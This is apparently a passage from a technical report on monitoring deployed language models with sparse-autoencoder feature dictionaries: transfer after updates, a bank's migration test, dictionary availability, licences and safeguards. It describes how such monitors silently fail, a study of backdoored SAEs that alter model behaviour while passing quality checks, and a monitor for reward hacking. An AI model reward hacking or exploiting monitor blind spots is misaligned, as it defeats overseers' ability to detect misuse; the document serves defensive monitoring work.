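Gupte and colleagues then compared the original dictionary with one trained from scratch on the pruned model. The two performed similarly on most measures. One measure was how well the model's predictions are preserved when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations (higher is better). For the attention output at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the original dictionary scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824. The original still scored 0.821 after the researchers removed a quarter of its weights. An outside monitor may therefore have little reason to train a new dictionary when a host has pruned a model this way.

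The paper's title refers to compressed models in general, but the experiments cover only pruning. The main measures describe the dictionary as a whole, not whether each feature still fires on the same tokens. Duan made that check for quantisation and found that most features failed it after simple rounding to 4 bits. The two results can't be compared directly because both the compression and the measurement were different. Duan's check would be easy to repeat on a pruned model, since it only requires running the same text through the original and pruned versions and correlating each feature's activations between the two.

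### Why a good average can hide a broken alarm

Reconstruction error is an average over every token, and a useful alarm feature fires on very few of them. Suppose a feature for forged documents should fire on one token in 10,000, and fine-tuning stops it from firing at all. If the dictionary's squared error is 1 on an ordinary token and rises from 1 to 3 on the tokens where the feature is now missing, the new average is

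$$\frac{9{,}999 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3}{10{,}000} = 1.0002.$$

The alarm has failed completely, but the average error has risen by only 0.02%. Farrell and colleagues measured a relative increase in loss more than 100 times as large, and they reasonably counted the transfer as successful.

Average loss can also improve without making a monitor any better. Chen, Engels and Tegmark kept the dictionary fixed and adapted the model to it. They inserted the dictionary's reconstructions into the running model, then trained small additions to the model's weights, called low-rank adapters, to bring its predictions closer to the original model's. With Gemma Scope, this removed 30–55% of the increase in loss that the reconstructions had caused.

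Those tests changed only the layers after the dictionary, so the activations it reads stayed the same and every feature fired exactly as before. The method may help researchers who need the model to run on reconstructed activations, but it would not help a monitor that only reads the features.

Two dictionaries can have almost the same reconstruction error and still contain different features. Li trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of Pythia-70M, a small research model, and their reconstruction error (FVU) ranged only from 0.1090 to 0.1094. Six of them differed from each other only in the random seed used to start training. Between dictionaries with different seeds, only 20% of feature directions had a single counterpart that matched them well.

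### Matching features in a new model

The problem is greater when a host replaces a model with its next generation. The dictionary may not run, because the new model's activations can have a different length. For example, activations have 3,584 entries in Gemma 2 9B and 2,560 in Gemma 3 4B. Even if the lengths match, the two models were trained separately, so the same concept need not have the same direction in both. Layer 20 may also serve a different function in each model.

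If the maker publishes a dictionary for the new model, feature 512 in the new list has nothing to do with feature 512 in the old one. An outsider has to find replacements for the old alarm features. One way is to match features by co-activation. The outsider runs the same texts through both models and computes the correlation between each old feature $i$ and each new feature $j$:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (f_{i,t} - \bar{f}_i)(g_{j,t} - \bar{g}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_{i,t} - \bar{f}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (g_{j,t} - \bar{g}_j)^2}}.$$

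Here $f_{i,t}$ and $g_{j,t}$ are the strengths of the two features on text $t$, and the bars mark averages. Two models often split text into tokens differently, so it is easier to compare each feature's maximum strength over a passage than its strength on single tokens.

The best match may still be a poor replacement. In this toy example, the new dictionary has split an old feature in two:

| Passage | Old "forgery" feature | New feature A | New feature B |
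|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Forged passport | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Genuine invoice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Features A and B each have a correlation of 0.58 with the old feature. A bank that kept only the best match would miss either every forged invoice or every forged passport. The sum of A and B reproduces the old feature exactly.

Li's experiment suggests that splits and mixtures like this are common. It tested how well one dictionary could reproduce another's attribution graph, a table of how much each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. The score was

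$$s = 1 - \frac{\lVert G - \hat{G} \rVert^2}{\lVert G \rVert^2},$$

where $G$ is the original graph and $\hat{G}$ the version rebuilt from the other dictionary. A perfect copy scores 1 and a table of zeros scores 0. Matching each feature with at most one counterpart gave a score of 0.22. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other dictionary gave 0.57.

Much of the missing information was in features that had almost fired. For the part of the graph that involved only active features, the combinations scored 0.85 when they could use every feature in the other dictionary, but 0.47 with only its active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Someone matching features should therefore compare the encoder's sums before the cutoff sets most of them to zero.

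These scores do not measure how well an alarm would keep working, because rebuilding a graph requires good matches at two layers and the test did not involve detecting anything. Pythia-70M is also far smaller than the models companies deploy. But Li tested a much easier case than a new model generation, since the model, layers and type of training data were the same. McDougall and colleagues released versions of some Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries trained with different random seeds, so an outsider could repeat the test on a larger model.

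### Sharing or translating a dictionary

A crosscoder avoids the need for matching by learning one dictionary for both models. *Gemma Scope 2* includes crosscoders that span several layers of one model, but the same method can span two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use it to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. In its basic form, a crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths from both activations and reconstructs each activation with its own decoder:

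$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{old}}\,x^{\text{old}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{new}}\,x^{\text{new}} + b), \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{old}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{old}} f + b^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{new}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{new}} f + b^{\text{new}}.$$

Each feature has one vector in the old model and one in the new. If its vector in the old model is close to zero, the concept may have appeared only in the new model. But Minder and colleagues warn that the training pressure to keep few features active can produce artifacts, so a feature that seems to exist in only one model needs further checks.

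Crosscoders are better suited to studying an update than to monitoring live traffic. The encoder takes activations from both models, so a host would have to keep running the old one. Someone also has to train the crosscoder, and most outsiders use a published dictionary to avoid that work.

Translating the old dictionary takes less training. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learn a map from one model's residual stream to another's and use it to transfer the weights of SAEs. If the map predicts the old activation from the new one as $x^{\text{old}} \approx A\,x^{\text{new}} + c$, then an old feature with encoder row $w$ and bias $b$ becomes

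$$w \cdot x^{\text{old}} + b \approx (A^{\top} w) \cdot x^{\text{new}} + (w \cdot c + b).$$

The translated feature is again a weighted sum plus a bias, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. The researchers found that small and large models represent text so similarly that this simple map can work. They transferred dictionaries between models of different sizes, so a bank moving to a new generation of model would still need to test the result. A map that is accurate on average could also be wrong for a rare feature, for the same reason that reconstruction error can hide a broken alarm.

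Two cheaper options may serve a bank just as well. It can run the old model and dictionary over a large collection of text, record where the alarm feature fires, and use those records as labels to train a linear probe on the new model. This requires no new dictionary, but the probe will reproduce the old feature's mistakes. Or the bank can give up reading the new model's internal state and run the old model alongside it as a monitor, as Rakuten does with Llama 3.1 8B.

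### A migration test

None of these methods guarantees that an alarm will still work on the new model, so the bank has to test the alarm before switching. Suppose the bank's host has fine-tuned the assistant again and the bank wants to keep the same dictionary. The numbers in this example are invented.

The bank first chooses a fixed set of reference texts: 10,000 responses that its staff have found harmless, 100 that help a customer forge documents and 100 that help write scam messages. These should come from the bank's own traffic where possible, because a public set of fraud examples might give a misleading result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether features in Gemma 2 dictionaries could detect answerable questions, and found that the features performed inconsistently on new kinds of data.

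The bank also writes down its conditions before it sees any results. The FVU may rise by at most 10%, no more than 1% of harmless responses may cause an alert, and the monitor must catch at least 80% of each kind of fraud. Without the last condition, a good result on forgeries could make up for a bad one on scams.

The monitor has one feature for forgery and one for scams, each with its own alarm threshold. The engineers run every text through both versions of the model, so none of the differences they measure come from the versions writing different answers. In this example, no harmless response exceeds both thresholds.

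| Measurement | Old model | New model, old thresholds | New model, new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| False alarms from the forgery feature | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| False alarms from the scam feature | 60 | 190 | 60 |
| Forgeries caught, out of 100 | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Scams caught, out of 100 | 86 | 71 | 48 |

The FVU rises by 3%, so the dictionary passes the first condition. If the bank stopped here, it would keep the monitor.

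The forgery feature behaves almost as before, but the scam feature sets off more than three times as many false alarms. The engineers read some of the flagged responses and find that the scam feature now fires on warnings about scams. Together, the two features flag 2.28% of harmless responses, so the old thresholds fail the second condition.

The engineers then raise the scam feature's threshold until it causes only 60 false alarms again. This brings the total false alarm rate back to 1%, but the monitor now catches only 48 of the 100 scams. Out of 500 real scams, it would catch about 240, compared with 430 on the old model. The number of false alarms would look normal, so the staff who review the alerts might not notice the problem for months.

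Small differences in the table mean little. When a monitor catches 90 of 100 examples, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \cdot 0.1}{100}} \approx 0.06,$$

or 6 percentage points. The fall from 90 forgeries to 88 could easily be chance, but the fall from 86 scams to 48 could not. A result of 82 would pass the bank's condition only narrowly, and the bank should collect more examples before relying on it. The engineers should also choose the new thresholds on one half of the harmless responses and count false alarms on the other half.

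The bank stops using the scam feature and keeps the forgery feature with its new threshold. To replace the scam feature, the engineers use half of the scam examples both to choose features again from the new model's activations and to train a linear probe. They test the new features and the probe on the other half. If the probe catches more scams at the same false-alarm rate, the bank has no reason to look for another scam feature.

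The reference texts all came from the old model, and the new one may help with fraud in words that the old one never used. Before the switch, the bank should therefore run several hundred test prompts about fraud through the new model, have staff mark the harmful answers, and check how many of those the monitor catches.

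## What depends on the dictionary maker

The migration test works only if the new model has a dictionary. An outsider whose host moves to a newly released model may have to wait months for one, or may find that nobody has made one.

### Which models have dictionaries

Neuronpedia, the website for browsing features, lists dictionaries by maker. Google and Alibaba have made them for many of their own models. Dictionaries for Meta's Llama models come from outsiders, mainly Goodfire and OpenMOSS, the group at Fudan University in China behind *Llama Scope*. Individual researchers such as David Chanin and Andy Arditi have made some that these groups have not. The table shows the situation in late 2026, with delays rounded to whole months.

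| Model | Released | Dictionary maker | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | June 2024 | Google | 1 month |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Google | 9 months |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B | April 2026 | Chanin and other outsiders | About 2 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | OpenMOSS, then Goodfire | 3 and 6 months |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | Goodfire | 1 month |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | None listed | |
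| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Alibaba | 12 months |
| Qwen3.5 | February–March 2026 | Alibaba | 2 months |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | None listed | |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | An outsider, for code only | Not stated |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Goodfire | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | January 2025 | OpenMOSS | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | None listed | |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | Arditi | 3 months at most |

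The largest model in the table with a dictionary is DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The 8B version of R1 is a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. Neuronpedia lists no dictionary for Llama 4 or DeepSeek V4 Flash, so outsiders may not be able to monitor newer large models with published dictionaries.

Delays are also hard to predict. Alibaba took a year to publish dictionaries for Qwen3 but only about two months for Qwen3.5, whose small and medium sizes were released between 24 February and 2 March 2026. When developers don't make a dictionary, other researchers may make one with spare computing power. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes dictionaries that researchers trained for two Gemma 2 models and one Gemma 3 model because they had compute left over at the end of a training programme.

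### Gemma 4

Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026), but in August Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation still covered only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The newsletter titles in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* up to 9 November don't mention an official suite for Gemma 4 either. Google could still release one, since Gemma 3 users waited nine months for theirs, though DeepMind now gives SAE research a lower priority.

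Outsiders have covered three of the five sizes:

- Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, list labelled dictionaries for one layer each of the E2B, E4B and 31B models.
- rhizomatous, in *gemma-loupe*, offers SAEs for all 35 layers of E2B, and *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* covers the chat version of the same model.
- Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, released SAEs for every layer of the 31B model.

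A download page alone doesn't show whether a dictionary fits the model a host runs. Chanin's E4B dictionaries, released through Decode Research, were trained on the base model. In *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, atawfeek tested them on the chat version. Their squared error on web text at layer 21 was about 269 times the error from always guessing the average activation (an FVU of 269), and at layer 7 it was about 1,000 times.

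The earlier studies of instruction tuning found losses of only a few percent, so this result is a large exception. atawfeek does not explain the cause, but found that leaving out the worst tokens made no difference. One person ran the test, and it has not been peer reviewed. It still matters because a monitor that runs only the encoder never computes the reconstruction error. The software would return feature strengths as usual, without warning the operator that they were meaningless.

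The repair took fairly little training data. Further training on about 25 million tokens per layer, half from web text and half from chats, lowered the FVU to between 0.13 and 0.19. The original training used a billion tokens.

### A code dictionary for Qwen3.8-27B

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, and someone outside the company has since made *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. It has a TopK SAE with 40,960 features for each of the model's 64 layers. Its maker trained each SAE on about 110 million tokens, drawn from code that Qwen3.8 had written and from public collections of coding exercises.

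The dictionary's maker wanted to use it to speed up the model. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them, which is faster than generating each token in turn. The draft model reads the large model's activations, and the dictionary helps decide which parts of those activations the draft model needs. Hiding the 1,000 features most specific to code, across five layers, cut the rate at which the large model accepted the guesses by 18.3%. Hiding random features had almost no effect, so the code-specific features carry information about code.

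A software company could try this dictionary for detecting insecure code. Our bank would have less use for it, because an SAE trained only on code had little chance to learn features for forged documents or scams. The maker also kept an earlier version, trained on 50 million tokens, that reconstructs the model's written reasoning better than the final version does. On the project's own measure, the reconstructions caused a loss of 8.5% with the earlier version and 16% with the final one. The extra training on code seems to have made the dictionary worse at this kind of text.

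### Losing a service and losing the weights

In September 2024, Goodfire launched a hosted interface for searching and adjusting the features of Llama 3 8B. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated both the interface and the API that let other companies' software use it. Anyone running a monitor that depended on the API would have had to rebuild it.

An outsider who has downloaded the dictionaries that Goodfire released in January 2025 can run the encoders on its own machines indefinitely, whatever happens to the company. Removing the weights from the download page would affect only people who had not yet copied them.

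A dictionary's feature labels are easier to lose than its weights. Goodfire kept the labels for its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary in the hosted interface, so someone with only the weights has no descriptions of the features. Neuronpedia lists Goodfire's 70B dictionary, so users of that dictionary have a second place to look for labels.

Even a large developer may leave the labels to another organisation. Google released the Gemma Scope 2 weights on 19 December 2025, but in late January Neuronpedia was still preparing its pages for them and expected to finish by 14 February. Neuronpedia limits how many requests a user can send, but offers its labels and example texts as downloadable files. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, ask people to use these files instead of fetching features one at a time. A bank should save the files with the weights when it builds the monitor.

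### How the maker's choices limit a monitor

Third parties who monitor a model with a published dictionary inherit its maker's decisions about which text to train on, which layers to cover, how many features to learn and how to label them.

The amount of training text limits how rare a concept can be and still get its own feature. A concept that comes up once in 10 million tokens appears about 100 times in a billion tokens but only 11 times in 110 million, which may be too few for an SAE to learn a feature for it. The mix of text matters too. rhizomatous trained on English web text and warns that the features may be worse in other languages. When Goodfire combined chats with web text for its first Llama dictionary, the features were more varied, but many more of them never fired or fired very rarely. Goodfire attributes this to each feature getting fewer examples when the variety of text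 grows but the total amount does not.

Many dictionaries made by outsiders cover only one layer near the middle of the model. This is a reasonable choice for research, but a monitor may need a later layer, as was the case with the toxicity features in Qwen-Scope. Goodfire suspects that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an SAE at one layer would capture only part of them.

More features don't help much if nobody has labelled them. Kruger's dictionaries for Gemma 4 31B have 43,008 features in each of 60 layers, or about 2.6 million. Two language models labelled 50 features per layer, about one in 860. When Kruger tested these labels on new examples, only 35.8% passed. Someone who uses labelled examples to select features can still use the unlabelled ones, but they won't turn up in a search of the feature labels for a word like "forgery".

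Labels can also be poor for the features that matter most. Goodfire found that many of the most influential features fire on punctuation or special chat tokens, where the model stores information about the preceding text. The language model that wrote the labels tended to describe only the token. An auditor would ignore a feature labelled as a full stop. Lin and Chanin add that labelling with a strong model is expensive, and that the result depends on subjective choices such as how to word the prompt and which examples to show.

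Some omissions are deliberate, such as the harmful features that Goodfire removed before releasing its dictionaries.

### When the developer supplies the tool

Google and Alibaba both publish tools for checking their own models. This creates a conflict of interest, because a developer gains if outsiders find its models safe. It could skip a layer, leave some features out, or train the model against a feature that outsiders rely on. It could also publish a mediocre dictionary and let people conclude there was nothing to find. None of the tests in the earlier sections found signs that a developer had done any of this on purpose.

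For the most part, anyone can test a dictionary whose weights are published, and people have done so. Duan, Tian and colleagues, and atawfeek all found problems with dictionaries that other people had made, with atawfeek working alone and using public data. DeepMind's own team published some of the most damaging results about its dictionaries. Outsiders can't test Rakuten's private dictionary this way, nor could they test one that was available only through an API.

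An outsider can also check whether a dictionary is missing information about a concept such as fraud by comparing probes on raw activations with probes on the dictionary's reconstructions, as Smith and colleagues did for harmful intent. But this requires labelled examples of fraud, so it can't reveal the absence of a concept that nobody thought to test. Outsiders also can't check what a developer doesn't publish, such as the cutoff Alibaba used to discard unusual activations.

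Using an independent maker reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove commercial interests. Goodfire sells interpretability services, and Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its supporters. A dictionary is therefore not necessarily neutral just because someone other than the developer made it.

### Licences

A company that builds a monitor needs permission to use both the dictionary and the model, and the two often have different licences.

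| | Licence | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | CC-BY-4.0 | Commercial use and changes allowed, with credit to Google |
| Kruger's and atawfeek's Gemma 4 dictionaries | Apache 2.0 | Commercial use and changes allowed, with notices kept |
| Decode Research's Gemma 4 dictionaries | None declared | Unclear |
| Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, the models themselves | Apache 2.0 | As above |
| Largest Qwen3.8 model | Alibaba's own | Some large businesses need a separate licence |

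The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* by McDougall and colleagues gives the dictionaries' license as CC-BY-4.0. This license suits a monitor because it allows commercial use and the maker can't revoke it from someone who follows the terms. Apache 2.0 offers much the same assurance.

A missing licence is a bigger problem than a strict one, because copyright law normally gives other people no general right to copy or adapt an unlicensed work. How far copyright covers model weights is unsettled. atawfeek released the repaired E4B dictionaries under Apache 2.0 but started from Decode Research's files, which declare no licence. A careful company would ask Decode Research for permission before using either version.

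The model's licence terms can also restrict the business. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, a company that offers the largest Qwen3.8 model as a service, or sells certain work assistants based on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes 50 million dollars in 12 months. Internal use is exempt, so a bank that monitors its own internal assistant would not need that licence, but a hosting provider might.

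### Safeguards and what they cost

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that inserting an altered SAE into a model can change the model's behaviour while barely affecting several standard quality scores.

A monitor can avoid this risk by reading the features without putting reconstructions back into the model, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The operator then can't use the features to steer the model, but a monitor doesn't need to. Reading the features this way doesn't make them accurate, so the operator still has to test them on labelled examples.

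Checking the files takes a few minutes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the contents. The bank should record the hash of the version it tested and compare it each time it installs the dictionary. Hugging Face, the site that hosts most of these files, also gives every upload an identifier, and the upload on Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* page has a "verified" mark. These checks can show that the bank has the file Google published, but not whether that file was any good.

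A linear probe makes a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the dictionary maker. Its main drawback is that it needs labelled examples. Running two monitors also produces more false alarms. If each flags 1% of harmless responses, together they may flag up to 2%, so the bank would have to limit each to 0.5% to be sure of staying within 1%. Both monitors read the same model, so a single update to it can break both.

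Li found that most features had no close counterpart in a dictionary trained from a different random seed, so a second dictionary could catch cases that the first one misses. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the bank could add the dictionaries from *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, though their makers say they did not tune the settings aggressively. But running two TopK dictionaries roughly doubles the encoder's computation, and both may share a blind spot if they were trained on similar text.

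ICA Lens is a stopgap for models that have no dictionary, and it takes less compute than training one. It uses independent component analysis, an older statistical method that looks for directions along which the activations' distribution is far from a bell curve. The project's page *Future projects* suggests using it on new models before anyone has trained SAEs for them, and offers a tutorial for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. Standard ICA finds at most one component per entry in the activation vector, so it can't separate as many concepts as an SAE with eight times that many features.

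### Training one's own

An outsider that trains its own dictionary chooses the training text, layers and width. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, did this for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They wanted to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits how its answers are scored instead of doing the task.

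The researchers fine-tuned each model once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking, then trained SAEs with 8,000 features on the last four layers, using activations from both versions. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart, and the monitor averaged the classifier's output over the tokens and layers. They then tested the monitor on versions left out of its training, including one fine-tuned on a mixture with only 5% reward hacking. The F1 scores for that mixture, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, were 0.91 for Falcon, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama.

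The study shows that a small team can build a complete monitor without a dictionary maker. It didn't compare the monitor with a probe on raw activations, so it doesn't show that the team needed SAEs. The classifier also learned which version of the model had produced an activation, and some differences between the versions may have nothing to do with cheating. Before classification, the researchers compressed the features into combinations of many features, so a reviewer could not easily tell which concept had caused an alert.

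The computing cost is modest for one layer of a model this size. Running a billion tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about

$$2 \cdot (8 \times 10^9) \cdot 10^9 = 1.6 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, and training an SAE with 65,536 features on the results adds about a fifth. A chip that manages 100 trillion operations per second would need a little over two days. A full suite is another matter, as the 110 petabytes of data behind Gemma Scope 2 suggest.

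Adapting someone else's dictionary takes even less computing time. At the same rate, 25 million tokens would take about 80 minutes per layer, so this is probably the best first step for an outsider whose host runs a chat version that the dictionary maker didn't cover. But it takes some skill. In atawfeek's first attempt at layer 21, the software restarted 7,343 dead features at too high a strength. They crowded out the working ones, and the share of variation that the dictionary explained fell from about 82% to 74%. Gentler settings and an extra round of training fixed the problem.
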